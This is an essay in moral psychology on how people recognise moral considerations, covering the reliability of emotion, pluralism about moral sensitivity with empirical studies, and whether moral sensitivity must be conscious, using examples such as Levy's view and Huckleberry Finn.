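The case against relying on emotion goes well beyond the effects of smells. Someone who grew up in a homophobic society may feel indignant when two men hold hands, although they are doing nothing wrong. Someone in a bad mood from a hangover or the noise of a neighbour's lawnmower may take offence at a harmless remark. If people always trusted their emotions, many of their moral beliefs would be false, and a habit that produces so many false beliefs seems unable to produce knowledge.

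Hutton accepts that emotions are unreliable, but argues that beliefs based on them need not be. A person with poor night vision can still have reliable beliefs about what they see, provided they suspend judgement after dark. In the same way, people can learn to suspend judgement when there are signs that an emotion is unfitting.

To show how much this could help, Hutton imagines Amina, who has 1,000 moral emotions, of which 800 are fitting. She has 200 negative feelings about her emotions, such as embarrassment at her anger, and 160 of these feelings accompany unfitting emotions. She also has 200 feelings of doubt, divided in the same way. The table shows what happens if she forms no belief when one of these warning signs is present.

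| Warning signs Amina heeds | True beliefs | False beliefs | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Negative feelings about the emotion | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| Those feelings and doubts | 752 | 8 | 98.9% |

The improvement is striking because each warning sign is itself misleading one time in five. But the example makes the generous assumption that the errors embarrassment misses are no harder for doubt to catch. Embarrassment misses 40 of the unfitting emotions, and doubt then catches 32 of these, or 80 per cent, which is the same rate at which it catches unfitting emotions in general.

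That is plausible for moods but not for prejudice. Suppose Ruth grew up believing that part-time staff are less committed than others, and feels irritated when one of them asks for a free weekend. The upbringing that causes her irritation also makes it seem natural, so she is unlikely to feel embarrassment or doubt. If the second warning sign caught only errors that the first had already caught, Amina would do no better than 95 per cent. If neither caught an error, she would be no more accurate than she was without them.

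Hutton suggests further checks, some of which would help Ruth more. She can ask whether her mood makes sense. A traveller who has been cheated by several people has reason to be on guard, but a woman irritated by a lawnmower has learnt nothing about her colleagues. She can also compare her reaction with her other beliefs, and notice that the same request from a full-time employee didn't irritate her. Finally, she can talk to someone else. If she and a colleague each had an independent 95 per cent chance of spotting a given error, there would be a 99.75 per cent chance that at least one of them would spot it. Because this depends on their judgements being independent, the colleague helps most if he doesn't share her background.

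Hutton concedes that people whose emotions are badly distorted throughout, or who have no warning signs to heed, can't gain moral knowledge from their feelings, however much they check them.

Checking also has a drawback, because it leaves Amina with no belief about 240 of her emotions, 48 of which were fitting. This may be acceptable if the aim is to avoid false beliefs, but a morally sensitive person also has to avoid missing moral considerations. Ruth can do better by asking Sam whether something is the matter, since a false alarm would take only two minutes of her time.

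People may also be able to make the emotions themselves more reliable. John Allman and James Woodward compare this with the way a nurse learns to recognise a sick baby. The nurse sees many babies, decides how to treat them, and finds out whether they get better, until she can respond correctly at once without being able to say how. Ruth can train part of her emotional response like this, because Sam can tell her whether he was upset. But she doesn't get clear feedback on whether he had good reason to be. An employee who loses an unfair privilege may be just as upset as one whose manager has broken a promise. If Ruth learnt only from other people's distress, she would learn to predict complaints, but not necessarily to tell which ones were justified.

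### Feeling and moral understanding

Someone can know that an act is wrong without feeling anything about it. Ruth can learn from her records that she broke a promise, and Eleanor can take Mary's word that eating meat is wrong. *The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding* accepts this, but argues that moral understanding requires feeling. It compares a person who knows without feeling to someone who has read that the sun is 1.3 million times the volume of the earth, but only really grasps this when shown a football next to an apple seed. On this view, Mary differs from Eleanor in the dismay she felt when she saw how farmers kept the animals.

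The emotion must be of the right strength as well as the right kind. If the victim of a gross racist injustice felt only slightly frustrated, she would not have fully grasped what had happened to her. On this account, grasping a general principle requires a disposition to feel suitable emotions about particular cases. Someone who grasps that lying is wrong tends to be angry when others lie to them and guilty when they lie themselves. But they are delighted to discover that their partner lied about going to the shops to hide plans for a surprise night at the opera.

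The paper objects that Hills's account of understanding makes some things too easy to understand, because it requires only abilities such as explaining why something is wrong. Most people can explain why the Holocaust was atrocious, and can recognise other genocides as atrocious for the same reasons, yet people commonly say that nobody can fully comprehend it. The emotional account explains this, because no human being could feel as much horror as the Holocaust merits.

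But people also say that they can't comprehend the distance to the nearest star, and no emotion is missing in that case. They may just be unable to imagine anything on such a scale. The football and the apple seed help without arousing an emotion. Requiring the right strength of feeling also gives odd results for people whose work exposes them to suffering. A nurse in her twentieth year on an emergency ward may feel much less than a student on his first day, but she understands far better what the patients are going through and what they need.

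A defender could say that the nurse is still disposed to feel more but has learnt to control the feeling. This is surely true of some nurses. In others the feeling has faded, yet they still relieve pain very well, and it would be strange to say that they no longer understand why pain matters. Hills's abilities seem enough for understanding why something is wrong.

Feeling is more plausibly part of appreciating how much something matters. The recall coordinator at Ford could presumably have explained why burning to death is bad, but by his own account the photographs no longer moved him. Suppose Ruth felt as little about Sam. She could list her promises to him and explain why each one counted, yet promises to keep his weekend free for a football match and for his father's funeral might seem equally important to her. Most people would feel the difference at once, but Ruth would have to work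 it out, perhaps by asking Sam what missing each event would mean to him.

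## Whether the different routes form one capacity

Ruth is an invented manager, so it is easy to imagine her failing on one route and succeeding on the other two. Pluralists about moral sensitivity think that real people can fail in this way too. They hold that moral sensitivity consists of several distinct mechanisms, none of which underlies all the others. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

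1. The propositional, situational and affective routes take different inputs.
2. Each route can fail while the others go on working.
3. Different kinds of practice improve them.
4. Mechanisms that differ in these ways are distinct.
5. So moral sensitivity is not one mechanism.

The first premise is true only of typical cases. Ruth applies a principle to something she believes, while her unease responds to Sam's silence. But her unease also depends on her belief that Sam is usually talkative, so the inputs overlap. Even a complete difference in inputs would be weak evidence for separate capacities, because one capacity can take different inputs, as sight does with stars and moths.

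The third premise is plausible but poorly supported. Managers can learn what sexual harassment is from an explanation, while radiologists need to look at many images. To establish the premise, researchers would have to train people on one route and find that the others did not improve.

The fourth premise is too strong, because parts of a single system can also fail separately. Some people lose their colour vision after brain damage but still see movement, and a few have the opposite problem. We still call vision one faculty, partly because both abilities depend on the eyes and on the same early stages of processing. Pluralists therefore also have to show that the routes don't all depend on some common mechanism for recognising moral considerations.

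### Perspective-taking and concern

Someone who passes one test and fails another may just have found the second one harder. A person who can lift 20 kilograms but not 40 doesn't have two kinds of strength. But if someone else fails the first test and passes the second, psychologists call the pattern a double dissociation, and treat it as evidence that the two tests depend on at least partly different mechanisms.

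Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010), in *Feeling, caring, knowing*, looked for a crossover between concern for other people and the ability to work out what they think. They tested 96 boys aged 9 to 16: 21 with psychopathic tendencies (conduct problems together with callous and unemotional traits), 21 with a diagnosis of autism, 23 with conduct problems but without the callous traits, and 31 in a comparison group.

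The researchers measured concern by asking the boys to imagine hurting another boy to get something they wanted, and to rate how much they would care about the consequences. To measure perspective-taking, they told a story about a boy who hides chocolate from a girl, and asked where each character thought it was or thought someone would look for it. They also showed the boys cartoons of two triangles whose movements suggested intentions such as trickery, and scored their descriptions.

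The boys with psychopathic tendencies cared less about the victim's feelings than the comparison boys did, but were not significantly worse at perspective-taking. The autistic boys were worse at perspective-taking but reported normal concern. When the two groups were compared directly, the autistic boys said they would feel worse about their own aggression, while the boys with psychopathic tendencies did better on the chocolate story.

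This is a double dissociation, but half of it depends on a test that almost everyone passed. Every boy with psychopathic tendencies scored 14 out of 14 on the chocolate story, and the autistic boys averaged 13.2. The triangles were harder. On their main score, the comparison boys averaged 13.75, the boys with psychopathic tendencies 12.26 and the autistic boys 11.19. Only the difference between the comparison and autistic boys was statistically significant. However, the boys with psychopathic tendencies scored slightly closer to the autistic boys than to the comparison boys, and with about twenty in the group, the researchers could easily have missed a real weakness.

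Lockwood, Bird and colleagues (2013), in *Dissecting empathy*, found a similar pattern among 110 adults from the general population. Psychopathic traits were associated with a weaker tendency to share other people's emotions, and autistic traits with weaker perspective-taking. According to the review *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, alexithymic traits, which involve difficulty identifying one's own emotions, also contributed separately to how far people shared others' emotions.

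The two groups overlap in some respects. *Patterns of Contagious Yawning and Itching Differ Amongst Adults With Autistic Traits* cites reports of general empathy deficits and trouble with emotional expressions in both. *Moral Agency, Rules, and Temporality* finds no consensus on whether autistic people lack empathy, partly because researchers measure it in different ways. The groups still have different profiles, but a simple contrast between knowing and caring doesn't fully capture the difference.

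These studies also don't test the three routes directly, because perspective-taking isn't one of them. It supplies beliefs about other people, to which someone can apply a principle, and it helps them grasp how a situation fits together. So the evidence separates feeling from understanding, but not the propositional route from the situational one. In addition, a boy who says he wouldn't care about his victim may still recognise that hurting the victim is wrong. In Rest's model, he might lack motivation rather than sensitivity.

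The questions also told the boys what other people felt. One described forgetting a friend's birthday and making him sad, so an autistic boy didn't have to work out that the friend was upset. In ordinary life he might have to, and if he failed, he wouldn't know there was anything to be concerned about. Perspective-taking and concern can therefore fail separately, even though concern often depends on perspective-taking.

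Jones and colleagues think the difference matters for treatment. They suggest that exercises designed to induce empathy may not suit boys who lack the basic capacity to feel for others, and that teaching these boys to recognise emotions might only make them better at manipulating people. This prediction fits the pluralists' third premise, but the study did not test it.

### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

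Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, seem to offer more direct evidence that the affective route can fail on its own. Greene (2018), in *Can We Understand Moral Thinking without Understanding Thinking?*, uses this region to explain responses to the footbridge dilemma, the version of the trolley problem in which saving five people means pushing a man off a bridge. In his account, the ventromedial region and the amygdala support an emotional response against pushing him. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, higher up and further to the side, supports a competing rule that compares costs and benefits.

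If this is right, damage to the ventromedial region should weaken the emotional response but leave the rule in place. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues reported that six patients with such damage were unusually willing to approve of harming one person to save several. The same year, Elisa Ciaramelli and colleagues found that the damage selectively affected judgements about personal dilemmas, in which the agent harms someone directly.

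But the text of a dilemma includes all the relevant facts. A patient who approves of pushing the man has just read that the man will die. The results are therefore better evidence of how much this harm matters to the patient than of whether the patient can recognise it. Similarly, the recall coordinator at Ford had the photographs in front of him.

The damage may also affect something other than the affective route. Cendri Hutcherson and colleagues reported in 2015 that separate brain areas represent emotional and utilitarian appraisals of a dilemma, and that the ventromedial region integrates them. If so, the patients may still have the emotional response, but without its usual influence on their judgements. Those judgements are good evidence that moral thinking has separable parts, but weaker evidence that the affective route is one of them.

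*The Disunity of Morality* (Sinnott-Armstrong, 2017) gives a clearer case from memory research, the patient H.M., whose brain lesions severely impaired his memory for events but left his memory for facts and skills largely intact. A moral equivalent would be someone who could no longer recognise any moral consideration by feeling but was as good as ever at finding broken promises and noticing who was missing from a meeting. None of the patients or groups described here is known to fit that description.

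### An fMRI study of moral sensitivity

Most brain-imaging studies of morality ask people to make judgements. In *The neural processing of moral sensitivity to issues of justice and care*, Robertson, Snarey and colleagues (2007) tried to isolate the earlier step of recognising a moral issue. They scanned 16 men on an executive business course while the men read about a day in the life of Bob, a marketing research analyst.

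The story came in 41 short segments. Six raised issues of justice, such as whether to falsify information for a report, and six raised issues of care, which concern people's needs and relationships. Twelve described ordinary business problems and 17 were neutral. The researchers never mentioned morality. They asked the men to press a button whenever they identified "an important point or issue", and compared brain activity around each press.

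Both kinds of moral issue activated the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate cortex and the posterior superior temporal sulcus more strongly than neutral events did. Care issues activated several other regions more strongly than justice issues did. Justice issues activated only one region more strongly, and only when the researchers relaxed their statistical threshold from 0.001 to 0.005. The researchers did not correct either threshold for the very large number of brain locations they tested, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

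The men also pressed the button 86 times for justice issues but only 54 times for care issues. They might have been less sensitive to care, or the care issues might have been less important to someone in Bob's position. They pressed it 85 times for strategic business decisions too, so pressing the button doesn't show that a man recognised an issue as moral.

People can recognise both justice and care either by feeling or by principle. Ruth could feel indignant about an unfair rota, and she could find out that an employee needs help by following a rule to telephone anyone who has been off sick for a week. According to UChicago News' *Brain scans link concern for justice with reason, not emotion*, the neuroscientist Jean Decety concluded from other research that a concern for justice is cognitively driven, but it doesn't follow that people recognise justice only by principle and care only by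 feeling. Robertson and colleagues also presented every issue in writing, without faces or voices, so their study did not compare the routes.

In a follow-up, *Mode of Effective Connectivity within a Putative Neural Network Differentiates Moral Cognitions* (2011), Cáceda, James and colleagues acknowledged that the earlier work had given "only partial support" for separate patterns of activation. They found that activity in the main regions was connected differently for care and justice. But their models of these connections fitted the data poorly on one standard measure, with an error of about 0.58 where researchers usually want less than 0.08, so the follow-up adds little to the case for two mechanisms.

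Robertson and colleagues link the brain regions that care and justice share to knowledge of oneself, memories of one's own life and taking other people's perspectives. These all have uses outside morality, so the shared regions may not be the common core of a single moral faculty. The results are what we would expect if people recognised different moral issues with an overlapping set of general abilities.

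### Whether moral judgements have anything in common

Philosophers have had a parallel dispute about moral judgement. In *Are moral judgments unified?* (2014), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Thalia Wheatley argue that moral judgements don't form a unified kind. A group of things is unified, in their sense, only if its members share a feature that supports important generalisations about what is distinctive of them. They consider and reject six candidates for this feature: content, phenomenology (what making the judgement feels like), force, form, function and brain mechanisms.

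Sackris and Larsen (2023), in *Are there “Moral” Judgments?*, point out that people have condemned masturbation and sex outside marriage without any plausible victim in view. This counts against harm, the obvious candidate for a content that all moral judgements share. Quigley (2015), in *Moral psychology and the unity of morality*, argues that norms of loyalty, authority and purity matter morally only because they tend to promote welfare, and that even people who value these norms are implicitly committed to this. Quigley may be right about what would justify the norms, but someone can condemn an impure act without thinking about welfare, so the argument doesn't show that the judgements have a common psychology.

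A common feeling is no easier to find. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Is moral phenomenology unified?*, considers the suggestion that people experience moral obligations as felt demands, based on a sense of what is fitting. He objects that descriptions like this either leave out some moral obligations or also apply to experiences that have nothing to do with morality. For example, a host may feel that offering guests a drink is fitting without thinking that morality requires it.

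The philosopher Victor Kumar argues that a cluster of features, rather than a single one, unifies moral judgements. Drawing on research with the moral/conventional task, he proposes that people think of moral judgements as serious, general, independent of authority and objective. These features tend to occur together but don't always, so a moral judgement can lack one of them, as a cat can lack a tail.

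Sackris and Larsen offer counterexamples in both directions. "You shouldn't smoke" depends on medical authority, and people often don't treat it as very serious. This example is weak, because most people who say it are giving health advice. Their better example is a four-year-old who is asked about touching a hot stove. The child will probably say that nobody should do it, even if a teacher allows it or they are in another country. That judgement seems to have the features in Kumar's cluster, but it is about safety.

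If Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley are right, moral sensitivity can't be a simple detector that responds to one kind of thing, as a smoke alarm does. A promise, a silence and a missing name have no obvious feature in common for it to detect. But a single flexible ability to learn could still handle such a varied list. Children learn that interrupting, staring and eating with one's mouth open are all rude, although these have little in common. The disunity of moral judgement is therefore stronger evidence against a simple detector than against single mechanisms in general.

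### Two kinds of moral expert

In *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce (2024) defend pluralism about moral expertise. One kind of expert, the epistemic authority, understands moral questions better than most people and can help others think them through. Examples include moral philosophers and hospital ethics consultants. The other kind, the skilled agent, reliably acts well but may not be able to explain how.

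Their example of a skilled agent is Julie, whom they take from Sliwa. Julie is honest, caring and kind, and responds to the morally relevant features of every situation she is in. If asked to explain herself, she may only shrug and say that it would be unkind not to help. An ethics consultant could explain the same case in detail and still behave badly at home.

Bina and colleagues reject the hybrid view that a real moral expert needs both abilities, because it would exclude many people to whom others can reasonably turn for guidance. They argue that a community needs experts for at least two purposes: advising on complex cases and setting an example in everyday conduct. Someone can serve one purpose well without serving the other.

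This is a good argument about whom to call an expert, but it doesn't settle how people recognise moral considerations. Julie and the consultant differ in what they can explain and how they act. Those are differences in moral competence as a whole, and the two might still notice the same things. The two kinds of expert also don't match particular routes. Julie uses a concept when she remarks on unkindness, and a consultant may first realise that something is wrong because a patient's hesitation makes her uneasy.

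The argument also divides moral expertise by function, whereas defenders of functional unity group different mechanisms by the function they share. Both can be right, because advising and setting an example are different jobs that both help people to act well.

### A shared task

Greene accepts that the brain has no mechanism specifically for morality, but thinks morality can still be a single subject. A motorcycle is mechanically more like a lawnmower than a sailboat, and a sailboat is more like a kite than a motorcycle, but motorcycles and sailboats are both vehicles because of what they do. Greene suggests that moral thinking is likewise unified by its function, which is to let otherwise selfish individuals enjoy the benefits of living together.

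That function is too broad to define moral sensitivity, because money and traffic lights serve it too. Recognising moral considerations is a narrower function, and Ruth's three routes all serve it. They therefore have functional unity, which a pluralist about mechanisms can accept.

Breakey (2018), in *Same duties, different motives*, describes a similar pattern in moral motivation. Across many cultures, people accept duties to keep their word, help those in need and refrain from violence and cheating, but they act on these duties from motives as different as empathy, honour and religious faith. If Breakey is right, different psychological states can reliably lead to much the same conduct. This evidence concerns motives rather than recognition, but it makes the idea that several mechanisms could serve one moral task less surprising.

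The routes can also correct one another. Ruth may feel irritated when a part-timer asks for a free weekend, then doubt her irritation when she sees how many weekends part-timers have worked. If she has checked every recorded commitment and found nothing wrong, her unease about Sam can lead her to look for one she never wrote down. The routes could not conflict in this way if they were unrelated.

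But separate mechanisms can also correct one another. A straight stick looks bent when half of it is under water, and a person can feel that it is straight by running a hand along it, even though sight and touch are different senses. Mutual correction is evidence that the routes deal with some of the same facts and that Ruth can compare their results, but not that they work in the same way.

### Weighing what the routes deliver

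Ruth still has to decide what to do about the considerations she has recognised. Keeping her promise to Sam means giving someone else his shifts, and inviting the objector risks a longer argument about the rota. If one ability weighs all such considerations, whichever route they came by, moral sensitivity might be unified at that stage.

Moral sensitivity includes recognising how features matter, so a critic who replied that weighing belongs to moral judgement instead would be only partly right. If Sam has told Ruth that he no longer wants his weekends free and would be glad of the extra pay, she has to see that her promise no longer counts against the rota. If she kept treating it as a strong reason, she would have misunderstood the consideration itself.

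There is some evidence that the brain has a common mechanism for comparing options. Greene points out that people seem to use the same neural pathways when they make moral judgements as when they trade off risk against reward. He also cites research by Ian Krajbich and colleagues that identified a common mechanism behind food choices and social decisions. If the different routes to recognising moral considerations meet in this mechanism, they share a process, but moral sensitivity is still not a dedicated faculty, because the process is also used for decisions that aren't moral.

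Kumar also argues that moral judgement is one kind of thing because two processes are integrated. On his account, conscious deliberation produces moral beliefs and unconscious intuition produces moral emotions. This could explain why a typical moral judgement involves both belief and emotion. However, a pluralist about the routes could accept this account, since it presupposes that there are two processes to integrate.

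Weighing is probably not a single ability either. Ruth sometimes has to compare amounts, as when she asks whether Sam or a colleague would lose more by working on Saturday. Seeing that Sam has released her from a promise is different, because comparing amounts would not reveal it. McDowell's virtuous person, for whom one reason silences another, doesn't balance the two. A manager could be good at comparing losses and poor at noticing when a promise has lapsed.

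The evidence from brain damage weakly supports the same conclusion. If the ventromedial prefrontal cortex did all the weighing, damage to it should disturb judgements about every sort of dilemma, but Ciaramelli and colleagues found a selective problem with personal ones. Personal dilemmas may demand more of a single mechanism, but in that case the patients' results can't be used to show that such a mechanism exists.

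People could recognise moral considerations in several ways even if they weighed them with a single ability. The pluralist conclusion is therefore probably right, although the evidence doesn't establish three fully separate routes. Feeling for other people and understanding them depend on at least partly different mechanisms. It is less clear that the propositional and situational routes do, since Ruth may recognise a colleague's absence as a moral consideration only because she has a concept of fair consultation. All three routes also draw on general abilities such as memory, and probably share some of the mechanisms for comparing options.

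### How much several routes can help

Having several routes might be useful because one can succeed where another fails. Suppose Ruth has three routes to noticing a given moral consideration, which succeed independently with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The probability that all three fail is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12, so she notices it with probability 0.88, compared with 0.6 if she had only the best route.

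The routes can also produce false alarms, making Ruth think there is a moral consideration when there isn't. If each does this 10 per cent of the time, again independently, the probability that none of them does is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, so Ruth will have at least one false alarm about 27 per cent of the time.

How serious this is depends on how often moral considerations arise. Suppose that 20 of Ruth's next 100 meetings raise one. Using only her best route, she would notice it in 12 of them and have false alarms in 8 of the other 80. Using all three routes, she would notice it in about 18 but have about 22 false alarms, so most of her alarms would be mistaken.

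She could ignore an alarm unless at least two routes agreed. This would almost eliminate false alarms, but she would catch only half of the considerations, fewer than with her best route alone. It would be better to take every alarm seriously enough to check it. Suppose her check clears 80 per cent of false alarms and wrongly dismisses 5 per cent of genuine ones:

| How Ruth responds | Considerations caught | False alarms |
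|---|---|---|
| Uses only her best route | 60% | 10% |
| Accepts an alarm from any route | 88% | 27% |
| Requires two routes to agree | 50% | 3% |
| Checks an alarm from any route | 84% | 5% |

All of this assumes that the routes miss different things. If the two weaker routes catch only what the best one already catches, the catch rate stays at 0.6. If their false alarms are still independent, Ruth will have false alarms 27 per cent of the time, so she would do better to rely on her best route alone.

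Real people are probably somewhere in between, because the same circumstances can impair several routes at once. Suppose Ruth is in a hurry half the time. Her routes catch a consideration with probabilities of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.6 when she is calm, and 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2 when she is rushed, so their averages are the same as before. At least one route now catches the consideration 99 per cent of the time when she is calm but only 58 per cent when she is rushed. The overall rate is about 79 per cent, instead of 88. A prejudice that affected both her feelings and what she noticed would have a similar effect.

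The check has the same problem as Amina's warning signs. A check helps most when it uses information that the original alarm did not, such as Sam's own account or the missing colleague's holiday dates.

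## Whether moral sensitivity must be conscious

Ruth can check an alarm only if she is aware of it. But suppose Sam's silence led her to put off the announcement even though she never noticed that Sam was quiet. It isn't obvious whether she would have recognised a moral consideration, and the answer depends partly on what it means to be aware of something.

### Two kinds of consciousness

In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two meanings of "consciousness". A mental state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with a toothache. It is access conscious if its content is available to reasoning, memory, speech and the control of action. If Ruth knows that her meeting starts at three and can tell a colleague or plan her lunch around it, her knowledge is access conscious, though it probably doesn't feel like anything.

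Feeling something and being able to report it and act on it usually occur together. Someone with a toothache, for example, can also tell someone and ring the dentist. To separate the two, philosophers imagine a zombie, a being that works exactly as a human does but feels nothing. If it touched a hot stove, it would scream and pull its hand away without being in pain. Philosophers disagree about whether such a being is possible.

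Someone who asks whether moral sensitivity must be conscious could have any of three questions in mind:

- Must the agent be aware of the morally relevant feature, such as Sam's silence?
- Must the agent be aware that this feature matters morally?
- Must the agent be a conscious being, able to feel anything at all?

Neil Levy and Nomy Arpaly disagree about how much awareness people need when they exercise moral agency on a particular occasion, whether they act well or badly. Jen Semler asks whether a being that was never phenomenally conscious could have the capacity for moral agency. An answer to one question doesn't settle the other. For example, an experienced driver changes gear without thinking about it, but that doesn't show that a being that had never been conscious could drive.

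### Awareness of the feature

Levy's central claim in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* is that people are responsible for an act only if they are conscious of the facts that give it its moral character. Levy means something close to access consciousness. According to Caruso's *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2015), a person is conscious of a fact in this sense if they could recall it easily, without a leading question, and it is already shaping what they think or do. They need to be conscious only of some of the facts that, as they understand the situation, make the act good or bad, not of everything that influences them.

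Levy reaches this conclusion in four steps:

1. When information becomes conscious, the brain broadcasts it to many systems that otherwise work separately. This is the global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed.
2. Only information that the brain broadcasts in this way can interact with the full range of a person's beliefs, values and goals.
3. So when unconscious information drives behaviour, the behaviour is inflexible and doesn't express the person's values.
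4. People are responsible only for acts that they control flexibly or that express their values.

One night in 1987, Kenneth Parks, a Canadian, got up from his couch, drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home, choked his father-in-law unconscious and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. Parks had a history of sleepwalking, and the court acquitted him. Levy suggests that sleepwalkers follow "action scripts", chains of well-practised movements in which each triggers the next. Parks could respond to the layout of the streets, but he was not conscious that his mother-in-law was begging him to stop, so her pleas could not engage his values.

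Levy's conclusion is about responsibility, but the third step of his argument also bears on moral sensitivity. If unconscious information can only set off fixed routines, it can't support an ability to recognise moral considerations in unfamiliar situations. But sleepwalkers are weak evidence for that step because their whole state of consciousness is abnormal. Their behaviour may show the limits of a sleeping brain rather than those of unconscious processes in someone who is alert.

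Caruso also describes how Levy uses an experiment on people who were awake. In 2005, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked participants to choose between a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other well educated. Participants rated whichever quality the man had as more important for the job. They were conscious of the criterion they gave, but not of the bias that had led them to it, so they never compared the bias with their belief in fair treatment. The experiment illustrates well how an unconscious influence can escape correction, but it doesn't show that unconscious influences are always bad.

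*Sensitive to Reasons* (Cecchini, 2022) takes a more favourable view of automatic conduct, treating moral sensitivity as a set of skills for acting well without the effort of deliberation. Cecchini borrows an example from the psychologist Gary Klein. A fire lieutenant led his crew into a house to put out what seemed to be a kitchen fire, but the water had less effect than he expected. He felt that something was wrong without knowing what, and ordered everyone out. The fire was in a basement he didn't know about, and moments later the floor collapsed.

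The lieutenant's decision is less of a problem for Levy than it may seem. The lieutenant knew that the water wasn't working and that his crew might be in danger, and he ordered them out to protect them, although he couldn't explain the danger. Similarly, Ruth could notice Sam's silence, sense that it mattered and postpone her announcement without being able to say more.

Cecchini contrasts the lieutenant with four police officers who were looking for a rape suspect in New York in 1999. They saw Amadou Diallo, an immigrant from West Africa, standing in the doorway of his building. Diallo, who was unarmed, reached into his pocket when they told him not to move, and they fired 41 shots and killed him. The officers' reaction was as automatic as the lieutenant's, so being automatic can't be what makes a response skilled. On Cecchini's account, a skilled person adapts to the situation and has a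 sense of when to stop and think. Perhaps the officers would have held their fire if they had been less sure of what they saw. People are ordinarily aware of feeling doubt, so awareness has a supervisory role even in this account of automatic skill.

In *Intelligent Automaticity in Moral Judgment and Decision-Making*, Ferrin (2016) also defends judgements that people make without reflection. In Ferrin's example, a woman asks her grandparents whether the war in Afghanistan is morally justified. Her grandfather, Steve, thinks for a moment, says no and lists the war's costs. Her grandmother, Debbie, says no at once, but can only add that it's obviously wrong. Ferrin argues that an automatic judgement like Debbie's can be good if it comes from values she holds implicitly.

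Debbie has just watched a news report about the war, so she may be well aware of the deaths and still be unable to cite them as her reason. People can be aware of a fact without deliberating about it, and they can deliberate without being able to explain their conclusion well. Ferrin's claim that good judgement doesn't require conscious reflection is therefore compatible with Levy's condition. Debbie's certainty alone doesn't show that she is morally sensitive, since a prejudiced person can be just as quick and just as sure. A verdict that changed with the facts would be better evidence, for example if she had doubts about condemning a war that had stopped a massacre while doing little harm.

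Matt King and Peter Carruthers also challenge Levy. They argue that people are never conscious of their own beliefs and desires, so responsibility can't depend on such consciousness. In *A role for consciousness after all*, Levy replies that their evidence need not worry philosophers. Whatever the evidence shows, being conscious of a fact is different from being conscious of one's belief in it. Ruth needs to be aware that Sam is quiet, and she can be aware of this without thinking about her own mind.

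Levy thinks the hurried students in the Good Samaritan experiment can be responsible for walking past the slumped man because they still understood what they were doing. This is plausible for the students who arrived looking anxious. But others said they hadn't realised at the time that the man might need help. If they were telling the truth, by Levy's own condition they were not directly responsible for leaving him there. They might still be to blame for an earlier choice, like the father who left his toddler by the pool.

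In the version where Ruth never registers Sam's silence, she still puts off the announcement because of it. If she did this only once, it would be a fluke. But if she reliably postponed difficult announcements when someone was upset, and not when they were just tired, it would be strange to deny that she was sensitive to distress in some way. Still, she couldn't ask Sam what was wrong, or consider whether his distress mattered more than getting the rota out on time. Awareness of a feature doesn't seem necessary for every response to it, but Ruth's sensitivity would be very limited without it.

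### Huckleberry Finn and awareness that something matters

A person can be aware of a fact but not of its moral importance. Many philosophers have thought this is true of Huckleberry Finn when he lies to protect Jim, believing that he is doing wrong. In chapter 16 of the novel, Huck has set off to report Jim when two slave hunters ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. He tries to tell them the truth, but the words won't come, and he says the man is white.

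In 1974 Jonathan Bennett described Huck's conflict over Jim as a contest between sympathy and a bad morality that Huck had learnt from a slave-owning society. By sympathy, Bennett meant fellow feeling of every sort, as distinct from judgements about what one ought to do. On this reading, Huck can't bring himself to hurt his friend, but he doesn't unconsciously recognise that Jim has a moral claim on him.

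Arpaly thinks this gives Huck too little credit. With Timothy Schroeder, she pointed out in 1999 that readers don't see Huck as a bad boy who does a good deed by accident. Her explanation, quoted in Clarke's *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (2020), is that Huck "constantly perceives data (never deliberated upon)" that show Jim to be a person like himself. He lies to the slave hunters largely because he has come to see Jim this way, without consciously realising it. Huck therefore acts for the reason that makes his act right, even though he has no idea that it is right.

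Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, calls this supposed condition moral blindsight. In ordinary blindsight, people respond to things in front of them, apparently without being aware of seeing them.

Zoë Johnson King objects that someone who has no idea she is doing a certain kind of thing does it by accident. If so, Arpaly's Huck does the right thing by accident and deserves no credit for it. Holton answers with the example of riding a bicycle. To turn without skidding, a cyclist first turns the handlebars briefly the other way. Most cyclists have no idea that they do this, but they don't do it by accident, because they have learnt to do it and do it reliably when they need to. The example shows that Johnson King's principle is too strong, and suggests how someone might respond reliably to a moral consideration without knowing it.

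But Holton doesn't think Huck is like the cyclist. The cyclist turns the handlebars too quickly to notice, whereas Huck watches himself change his mind. Huck also knows that he and Jim trust each other, which gives him grounds for thinking there is something good about protecting Jim. When Twain revised the episode for a reading tour in 1895, he had Huck say that he "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". This Huck is aware of being pulled between two moral views.

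Arpaly has replied that her argument doesn't depend on reading Twain correctly. That is fair if she needs only a possible case, but a claim about how people actually recognise moral considerations needs realistic ones. She and Schroeder also cite the Oskar Schindler of Steven Spielberg's film, who saves Jewish workers while regarding himself as a cynical businessman. Holton objects that Thomas Keneally's book, on which the film is based, describes a man who was disgusted by Nazi violence from early on and knew why he was helping. Keneally based the book on interviews with people who had worked for Schindler.

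Holton accepts that moral blindsight is possible but expects it to be rare. People like to think well of themselves, so they have a motive to notice when they are acting for good reasons. Sympathy also tends to produce moral beliefs directly, much as seeing a chair produces the belief that there is a chair.

Clarke bases a different objection on the last part of the novel. Huck could easily free Jim from a locked cabin, but he goes along with Tom Sawyer's plan to stage an elaborate escape like those in adventure stories. For three weeks the boys fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders. They hide a piece of brass candlestick in Jim's food, and when he bites on it and damages his teeth, Huck is pleased with how well it worked. Even in chapter 16, Huck is shocked that Jim plans to free his own children, and sympathises with the man who owns them. Clarke doubts that Huck ever perceives Jim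 as a person, and concludes that people need conscious moral deliberation to overcome the bad assumptions they grew up with.

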